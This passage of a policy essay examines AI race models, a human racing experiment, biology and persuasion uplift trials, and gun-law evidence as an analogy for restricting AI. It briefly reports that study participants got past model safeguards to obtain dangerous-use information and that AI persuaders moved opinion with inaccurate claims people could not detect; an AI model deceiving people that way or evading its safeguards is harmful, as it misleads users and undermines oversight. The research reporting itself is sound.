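The teams in that race choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more capable system is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and this risk can grow with the gap. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

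When two level firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If they keep pace with safety instead, profits grow at *g*(α − β), with no risk of disaster. Pacing is therefore better for the two firms together than racing forever only if the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) is above (1 − *g*)(α − β). For example, if racing would raise profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, racing is better for the firms' own profits when the hazard is below 5% a year.

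Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

- When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone, and lasting mutual restraint is not.
- When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- When it is high, only pacing survives.

Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour pacing. But the racing equilibrium persists even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

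Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. If a firm can keep new systems secret until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain by breaking away. The firms in this model care only about profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted society's losses, so the controllers' motives matter here too.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) look more closely at detection and trust in an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*. They assume that a firm that stops can never restart, and that the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the race has a limit. In one example, two firms share a prize. They stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 if there is no rivalry over the shares, but can carry on until it reaches 0.8 if rivalry is moderate.

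If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever can become self-enforcing, and disaster is then certain. The first firm to stop falls behind its rival and remains exposed to the danger until the rival notices.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. In the setting they analyse, stopping together is always better than continuing, but with low trust every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In the intermediate range, faster detection can do harm before it helps, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

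These results are compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information. Knowing that a rival is close behind encourages a team to cut back on safety, but being able to check that a rival has stopped lets the team stop too. A transparency rule could have either effect, depending on what it reveals.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the incentive to race through the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' own joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

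Gan explains the gap by asking how much a month's delay has to reduce the hazard before a lab accepts it. He calls this the hurdle. Under the common rule it is just the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. For a racing lab it is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving a month earlier, and π the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With *N* = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Of this, 0.25 points are discounting, 0.50 come from the fact that each lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, and 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

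The contest's share is large mostly because of how Gan set up the calculation, which attributes to the contest whatever the other two forces don't explain. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research into new capabilities, and chose κ to produce that result.

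He acknowledges this, and also that his result depends on the order of removal. Removing the contest eliminates over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk if he does it first, but only about 39% if he does it second. The average is 65%, or 44% if the original risk is 25% instead of 75%.

Gan's scenario also assumes that delay is beneficial because every extra month lets safety researchers learn something that makes later systems less dangerous. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong the exposure, so racing labs would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

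The scenario is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. If a rule required every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, but set no limit on speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would offset some of the reduction by moving more of their remaining computing power into capability research. If one lab slowed down alone, its rivals would slow down only part of the way, so the industry would get only part of the benefit of a common rule. Even a common rule that allowed at most a year's delay would reduce the risk to 47%.

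In Gan's calculation, the risk also rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four, even though he holds the total danger at any given speed constant. He reports a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) that splitting the industry among more labs shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In Gan's version, each new lab adds its own computing power. If each lab also adds its own danger, individual labs may do less research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

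In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan adds that real publication is slower and incomplete, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. People who wanted to misuse the findings would also read them, so this kind of openness would weaken the Type-2 pressure to race but make Type-1 dangers harder to contain.

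### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back when the hazard is high enough, but Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a larger catastrophe doesn't restrain a race at all.

A simplified version shows why. Let *q* be the chance that deploying a powerful AI ends in ruin, *D* the cost of ruin to each side, *V* the value of being first and *S* the value of being second. If a rival is about to deploy, the two options are worth:

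- go first: (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*;
- wait: (1 − *q*)*S* − *qD*.

The difference in value between going first and waiting is (1 − *q*)(*V* − *S*), which doesn't depend on *D*. With *V* = 100, *S* = 0, *q* = 0.5 and *D* = 1,000, going first is worth −450 and waiting is worth −500, so going first is better even though both are terrible.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational players deploy at an expected loss. The region grows with *D* because a larger disaster causes more deployments to have an expected loss without deterring any of them.

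The cancellation depends on the rival going ahead anyway. If waiting led the rival to wait too, waiting would be worth 0 in this example and nobody would deploy. Tan contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He says their model applies before a race starts and his applies once one is under way. That can't be the whole difference, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are already developing AI and can still slow down. A more important difference is whether each side can see the other hold back in time to do the same.

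The cancellation also depends on both sides being equally dangerous. Suppose a lab thinks that its own AI would cause ruin with probability 0.4 and its rival's with probability 0.5. The expected losses from ruin no longer cancel, and going first reduces the lab's expected loss by 100, which favours racing. This reason to race becomes stronger as the disaster gets worse. Two labs can each believe that they are the more careful one, and putting well-meaning people in charge of both wouldn't help if neither trusted the other's competence.

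Tan proposes two remedies. One is liability for the deployer, which has to reach 2*D* in his two-player game. The other is sharing the prize, so that whoever comes second loses less. Tan accepts that nobody could collect damages after an extinction, but he argues that the threat of liability still works beforehand because a developer can't tell whether a misaligned AI would cause a survivable disaster or a final one. This seems to require a developer that takes survivable disasters seriously and can't escape liability by going bankrupt.

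### Is the unsafe way faster, and does the winner take all?

Most of these models assume that careless work is faster. *Racing to the Precipice* subtracts a team's safety level, *s*, from its capability, *c*. *To regulate or not* (2019) sets the speed of safe developers at 1 and the speed of unsafe ones above 1, and it also deducts an amount from the safe developers' payoffs. In the experimental game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe move advances a company by 1.5 steps and a safe one by 1. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes its race as "deliberately stylised". Such games can test how people respond to a trade-off between speed and safety (see the next section), but they aren't evidence that AI developers face one.

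The assumption of a trade-off is plausible for a test that delays a product, and the engineers who switched off the Uber car's emergency braking evidently thought they faced one. It is weaker where safety work makes a product more useful. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI agents make tasks cheap to carry out, the scarce resource becomes people's capacity to verify what the agents did. A company that is good at verification would then have an advantage over its rivals.

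Catalini and colleagues don't expect this to happen automatically. They think it becomes rational for a firm to deploy agents whose work nobody has checked, because the firm keeps the gains while much of the hidden risk falls on others. This pressure exists whenever slower competitors lose business, even if there is no finish line to race toward.

A single prize is the assumption that seems most far-fetched. Tan assumes that the value of second place is about zero because the first side to build a superhuman AI would dominate everything else. In Gan's scenario, coming first helps but doesn't settle who leads, for example because customers can switch to a later model. Halving the advantage of arriving early lowers the risk in his scenario from 75% to 49%, so a weaker prize slows the race considerably but doesn't end it.

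It also matters who suffers from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues give every firm a payoff of 0 after a disaster, which implies that all of them suffer equally. *To regulate or not* instead assumes that the risk falls only on the unsafe developer. Self-interest is a better safeguard in that case, because a developer that cuts corners can't expect its rivals to share the consequences.

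Fudenberg and Koh's two papers show that a great deal depends on whether rivals can check on each other, but not how well anyone could do it. The political scientist Matthew Rendall and co-authors Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that current tests of its capabilities are imprecise. They also mention that advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements.

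### Is it a race at all?

Some critics think talk of an AI arms race is exaggerated and could bring about the race it describes. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI didn't amount to an arms race, but that the perception of one could lead militaries to cut corners on testing. Rendall and colleagues write that a narrative of a race with China has taken hold in the United States, citing, among other works, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues on technology actors as "power brokers".

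Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but they fear the United States could provoke it into doing so. They quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation of a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. They argue that either side could lose such a race, and that it could also lead to war or to humans losing control of AI.

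*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing may not be in a country's own interest. Supporters of racing describe something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters think, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race, so a country can't treat its rival's behaviour as fixed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, goes further and argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

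One reply is that these arguments are mainly about countries, while most of the models above describe firms. American labs can compete with each other for customers and investment whatever the Chinese government wants. This doesn't refute the point about language, which Fudenberg and Koh's results make somewhat more precise. At intermediate levels of hazard, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so what each side expects of the other can decide which one happens. Politicians who keep saying that the rival will never stop also lower trust, and when trust is low enough, every equilibrium in *Racing to Ruin* ends in disaster. But when the hazard is low enough that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, calling it something other than a race wouldn't slow anyone down.

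## Experiments on racing and on what AI adds to a user

The models in the last section assume that competitors respond to each other's moves, and researchers can check this by having real people play a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes one such test, in which pairs of strangers ran rival companies for small sums of money. This test is relevant to the reply from competition, while trials of uplift are relevant to the tool view because they compare what people can do with and without AI.

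### A race between two strangers

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Of these, 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. Software paired the participants at random. In each round, both members of a pair chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each then saw the other's choice. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average.

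The company that had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Players also earned points each round. If both chose the safe option, they got 1 point each, and if both chose the unsafe one, they got 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player got 0.6.

Only players who won or tied could lose their earnings because of unsafe development. Their chance of losing everything they had earned in the race was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing it all. Different groups played with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

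The table gives the expected points, calculated from the paper's formulas, for players who make the same choice in every round. The last column gives the share of participants' choices from the second round on that were unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Actual unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
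| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At a maximum of 60% or 90%, two players who stay safe earn far more than two who race, and neither would gain by playing unsafe throughout. But if one player always plays unsafe, the other does better by playing unsafe too, even at 90%. This resembles the intermediate range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and restraint are both equilibria.

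People facing a maximum risk of 90% still chose the unsafe option more than half the time, partly because a tiny lead wins the whole prize. If one player stays safe for nine rounds and the other plays unsafe just once, the unsafe player wins with only a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points instead of 59. Occasional unsafe play therefore raises a player's expected score considerably, as long as the rival doesn't respond.

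### What the players responded to

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. The researchers later added the 10% version, and people played unsafe somewhat more often in it, by about a third of a standard deviation. The paper's main findings come from exploratory analyses prompted by the failed predictions.

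The clearest finding is that players responded to their rival's last move. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played unsafe as after the rival had played safe. A player who chose unsafe half the time after a rival's safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an unsafe one. The effect was smaller in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline. In that analysis, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.3 for players who had just played safe themselves, and chance could explain a difference of that size (p = 0.057).

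The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. In simpler analyses that don't separate players by their last moves, players who are ahead instead seem slightly more likely to play unsafe. The data are too fragile to establish that players took more risks when behind, though it would make sense for them to do so, because a player in this game can't catch up by playing safe.

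The failed prediction about risk appetite may matter as much to the reply from competition as these findings do. If bold and cautious people play alike, replacing one with the other won't make the race safer. However, one choice among six gambles is a limited measure of character, and it doesn't capture how much someone cares about harming others. Players who opened with an unsafe move, before their rival had done anything, also had somewhat higher odds of playing unsafe later, so personal tendencies probably still had some effect.

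### What the game leaves out

The experiment had no participants who developed their technology without a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition and how much came from the extra points for unsafe rounds.

Players also risked only their own earnings, whereas the main worry about AI developers is that they might impose risks on everyone. People might be more careful if strangers could get hurt, or less careful if someone else would bear the loss, and the game doesn't test either possibility.

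The participants' average age was 28, almost half were South African, and they played for about 20 minutes for a bonus of up to £5. Companies, by contrast, have boards, investors, regulators and staff who can resign in protest. Governments have intelligence services to watch their rivals and can negotiate treaties. Some of these differences would make racing more likely and others less, so the percentages in the table can't be used to estimate how often a laboratory would cut corners. At most, the experiment suggests that ordinary people often respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, even when both would be better off holding back.

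### How to measure uplift

To measure uplift, researchers give similar people the same task and randomly choose some to have access to AI, while the rest use ordinary means such as web searches. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated than those who don't.

Measuring what AI adds to a user is different from testing the model alone. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But a beginner may not know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer, or have the practical skill to act on a right one.

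Trials with people take longer than tests of a model, and developers have rarely published them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, with such a trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a version of Anthropic's model Claude without safeguards. A trial like this shows whether AI improves a written plan, but not whether anyone could carry the plan out.

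### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of practical biology tasks that also have dangerous applications. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

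Hong and colleagues had chosen three core tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks.

The trial isn't good evidence that AI had no effect either. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, such as a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

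Other results from the trial point to some benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI mildly reducing the chance of success, having no effect, or more than doubling it. The upper end of the interval makes a very large uplift from these models unlikely under these conditions.

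Participants who had AI rated it as less helpful at the end than near the start, while those who didn't have it became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Novices with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval of 2.6 to 6.9. On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the tools. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

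The simplest explanation for the two studies' different results is that AI helped much more with knowledge than with practical skill, but this is probably only part of the reason.

### Why the result for 2025 doesn't settle the question now

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the laboratory trial's chat logs and notebooks. One task included a decision that participants could make entirely at a computer before starting the practical work. Of the 60 people with AI who got that far, the original analysis counted 56 as having got it right. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the notebooks that only 29 had used the right approach in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29.

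Some of those who took the wrong approach might have failed at the practical work anyway, so 41% may be too high. Even so, lack of practical skill seems to have mattered less than the headline result implied, and bad advice seems to have mattered more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice and made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models were also worse at answering badly written questions, which beginners tend to ask.

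This matters because better models can correct bad advice but not a user's poor manual skills. A new trial still might not find a large uplift, because users who get past one obstacle may meet another, and they may not follow the better advice.

Models also change faster than anyone can run a trial. In a post for METR, one of the laboratory trial's authors writes that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. He proposes running trials about every six months, and says the main difficulty is finding people to organise them rather than the cost, which was $1.9 million for this one. He also thinks a trial might underestimate what determined people could do, because it takes time for users to learn to use a model and for others to build tools around it.

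No research group appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models, but there is some evidence from written tasks. Anthropic's April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview lists two biology uplift trials. In one, according to the online summary *Section 2*, people using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Another summary, *claude mythos preview*, gives 11.6 for people with only the internet.

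If these second-hand figures are right, AI more than halved the number of serious errors. But the even older Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.6, better than its successor, so small differences between models may be noise. A protocol with four critical failures could also be as useless as one with eleven.

### AI against expert persuaders

Persuasion research has better data on 2026 models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

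In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI model or a human trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

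| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The human experts were 56 debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and had prizes of up to £1,000 as an incentive to try hard. In the second experiment, 43 of them competed again after about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

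The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up.

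The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group's, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the first three experiments, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations about four and a half months later. The participants were also paid to talk to a stranger in writing, whereas a political campaign would struggle to get 14 minutes of most voters' attention. A friend or an in-person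 salesperson might be more persuasive than the humans in this study.

This isn't strictly an uplift trial, because the AI replaced the human persuader instead of helping one. But it gives a rough idea of what AI adds for someone who would otherwise do the persuading personally or hire somebody else. An ordinary person who hands the conversation over to AI increases the effect from about 5 points to about 13. Someone who already employs champion debaters gains much less per conversation, although AI can also hold thousands of conversations at once.

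### When the tool changes who can do harm

The size of uplift determines how much of the tool view survives. Let *R* be the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. If a developer withdraws the AI, the same people keep trying and none of them finds a substitute, the number of successes falls by a share of

1 − 1/*R*.

If *R* is 1, withdrawing the AI achieves nothing, because anyone who succeeds with it would have succeeded without it. Only the actors, the materials they need and the defences against them matter in that case. At the laboratory trial's estimate of 1.4 per task, about 30% of the successes depend on AI. The share rises to 62% at 2.62, the top of the trial's interval, and to 80% at 5, as in the first section's invented example.

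A large ratio doesn't necessarily mean a large risk, because almost nobody may achieve or attempt the thing it measures. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Before they knew the laboratory trial's result, their median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. After they learned that AI hadn't measurably helped, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

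Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk then rose to 0.7%, a little more than double the original 0.3%. A fivefold increase in novices' success rate doesn't produce a fivefold risk because an attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out, and because the forecasters' definition of an outbreak included accidental leaks from laboratories. These figures are opinions from a group that had just overestimated how much AI would help, but they suggest that people who study the subject treat the tool and the actor as separate parts of the risk, as the formula in the first section does.

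Uplift can also increase the number of people that actor control has to cover. When a dangerous task takes years of training, few people can do it, and those who can usually work in institutions where colleagues might notice something wrong. If AI lets beginners do the same task, the authorities have to worry about millions of people instead of thousands, and screening them all would flag far more innocent people. Strong uplift therefore makes actor control harder and tool control more worthwhile.

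The persuasion results show how tool control and actor control could both matter for one technology. The user still decides whether the AI raises money for a charity or a fraud. But the experiment with shorter, slower messages shows that changing the system can remove its advantage over expert humans, at least as long as the user can't undo the change. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models would also gain influence, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for.

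Most of this evidence concerns beginners, who are the easiest to recruit for a trial. The effect on trained teams designing something new is harder to test, because experts are scarce and it is hard to define success for something nobody has made before. A small percentage gain for such a team could matter more than a large one for beginners, because the team is already much closer to succeeding.

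## What happened when other dangerous tools were restricted

When a government takes away a dangerous tool, people may find a substitute, break the rule or give up. Uplift trials measure how much a tool helps the people who use it, not how they respond to losing it. Older technologies offer some evidence on that response. Gun laws and pesticide bans help to compare tool control with actor control, while the history of nuclear and biological weapons shows whether rivals can hold back.

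### Gun laws in the United States

Some American gun laws restrict kinds of weapon and others restrict kinds of buyer, so the two approaches can be compared fairly directly. In January, the research organisation RAND (2026) published the fifth and last scheduled edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, which reviews 207 studies on 18 types of law. RAND grades the evidence for each law's effect on each outcome, from inconclusive through limited and moderate to supportive. RAND's *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) defined "limited" to mean that at least one study without serious flaws had found a significant effect and no equally strong study contradicted it. The grades measure confidence, so a law with a small, well-documented effect can outrank one with a large but poorly studied effect.

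The table shows the most relevant grades. Most come from Napoletano's summary in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (2026). The inconclusive grades come from passages of the review quoted in NRA-ILA's *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026). "Assault weapons" are, roughly, semi-automatic guns with military-style features.

| Law | What it restricts | Outcome | Evidence |
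|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on assault weapons | Weapon | Homicides and mass shootings | Inconclusive |
| Ban on high-capacity magazines | Weapon | Homicides | Inconclusive |
| Ban on high-capacity magazines | Weapon | Fewer mass shootings | Limited |
| Background checks by dealers | Buyer | Fewer firearm homicides | Moderate |
| Background checks on private sales | Buyer | Fewer homicides | Moderate |
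| Permit to purchase | Buyer | Fewer homicides | Limited |
| No guns for people under domestic violence restraining orders | Owner | Fewer killings of partners | Moderate |
| Safe storage | Children's access | Fewer firearm deaths among the young | Supportive |

The evidence for checking buyers is stronger than the evidence for banning types of weapon, as the tool view would predict. NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, concludes from the review that the evidence doesn't show that bans affect violent crime. Its article doesn't mention the review's grades for background checks.

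But Rosanna Smart, who oversees the review, told The Trace (2024), a news site about gun violence, that weak evidence doesn't mean a law is ineffective or not worth trying.

American gun bans are also a poor test of tool control. A 1997 study funded by the Justice Department found that the weapons and magazines covered by the federal ban of 1994 to 2004 had been used in only a modest share of gun murders. According to a 2004 follow-up, renewing the ban would probably have small effects at best, and perhaps effects too small to measure. Americans already owned many guns, and RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found limited evidence that sales and prices rise before a ban takes effect. Anyone who couldn't buy a banned rifle could still buy another gun, so we can learn little from these results about restricting a tool that has no close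 substitute.

Some reviews have found stronger evidence for licensing than RAND's did. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* covers studies that compare a place with a weighted average of similar places. It found compelling evidence that licensing all buyers prevents firearm deaths, and mixed results for other policies.

Safe-storage laws, the best supported in the table, require owners to keep their guns away from children but don't restrict which guns are legal or who can own them, so they don't fit either side of the dispute. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) also gave the top grade to two findings about carrying and using guns: firearm violence rises when states have to issue concealed-carry permits to anyone who meets basic criteria, and when they widen the right to use deadly force in self-defence. People debating which guns to ban and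 which buyers to refuse can easily overlook laws on how guns are stored, carried and used.

Several laws together may reduce firearm deaths more than any one of them alone. Smart and a colleague estimated that firearm mortality was 20% lower in the states with the most restrictive laws than in those with the most permissive, according to The Trace. Such estimates are uncertain, though. Murphy and Morral (2026), in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, point out that researchers who combine laws into a single index assume the laws are interchangeable, but the table suggests they aren't.

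### Australia's 1996 law

Australia went much further after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Its states and territories banned self-loading rifles and self-loading and pump-action shotguns, and the government bought them back. *What Happens When Guns Are Taken Away*, a review for RAND (Ramchand and Saunders, 2021), puts the number bought back by August 2001 at 659,940. One estimate is that the buyback removed about a fifth of the country's guns. The share of households with a gun fell from 15.3% around the time of the ban to 6.2% in 2004–2005.

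The same agreement required gun owners to have a licence and a "genuine reason" for owning a gun, register every weapon, store it securely and wait 28 days for each purchase. Australia therefore adopted tool control and actor control at the same time, and almost no study can separate their effects. The exception is Leigh and Neill (2010), which found that firearm suicides fell more in states where people handed in more guns per head.

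Rates of firearm suicide and homicide were already falling before the law, and they kept falling after it. The firearm suicide rate was 3.55 per 100,000 people in 1979, 2.14 in 1996 and 0.72 in 2013. Over the same years, the firearm homicide rate fell from 0.75 to 0.40 and then to 0.15. Researchers disagree about whether the law made the rates fall faster.

*Australia's 1996 gun law reforms*, a 2006 study, found that firearm deaths fell at least twice as fast after the reforms as before. According to Ramchand and Saunders's summary of its figures, firearm suicides had been falling by about 3% a year and then fell by about 7% a year. Other suicides had been rising by about 2% a year and then fell by about 4% a year, so people denied a gun don't seem to have turned to other means in large numbers. But the fall in other suicides also suggests that something besides the gun law was reducing suicides,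 such as the national youth suicide strategy.

A 20-year follow-up of Australia's 1996 gun law found that total firearm deaths fell by 5% a year after the law, compared with 3% a year before it, according to Macquarie University. The trend in firearm homicides did not change significantly. *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths* looked for breaks in the trend without assuming when they happened, and concluded that the law had no large effect on either homicide or suicide. Another team applied the follow-up's method to data from before 1996 and found apparent effects in several years when there was no such law. *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018) found no additional benefit for firearm suicides. Gilmour and his colleagues, who ran that study, think broader changes to gun laws in 1991 probably mattered more, the Los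 Angeles Times (2018) reported.

The evidence on mass shootings is more striking. Australia had 13 shootings with at least five victims killed in the 18 years before the law. Medical Xpress' *Gun laws stopped mass shootings in Australia* (2018) put the odds that chance explained the next 22 years without one at one in 200,000. That is strong evidence that the rate changed, though it can't show why. The dispute reopened after the Bondi Beach attack in December 2025. Many Australians argued that the 1996 law hadn't gone far enough, while The Federalist's *There’s No Evidence Australia’s Strict Gun Control Laws Are Effective* (2025) attributed the law's reputation to flawed statistics.

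By 2017 Australians had about 3.2 million registered guns, as many as in 1996. *Australian gun control*, by Campbell, Predavec and Grundy, reports that there are now more guns than ever and still no national register. But the share of residents with a gun licence fell from 6.5% in 1997 to 3.6% in 2016. The kinds of gun in circulation and the number of people with access to one may matter more than the total number of guns.

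A buyback wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because people could hand it in and keep a copy. A hosted model is easier to control than a gun, since its provider can monitor how customers use it and withdraw it from all of them at once. Banning a general AI model would also prevent far more legitimate uses than banning a semi-automatic rifle. The effects of AI restrictions will be harder to measure, too. Researchers still disagree about the effects of gun restrictions after decades of data on guns that changed little, and an AI model may be obsolete before even one year of data is available.

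### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka

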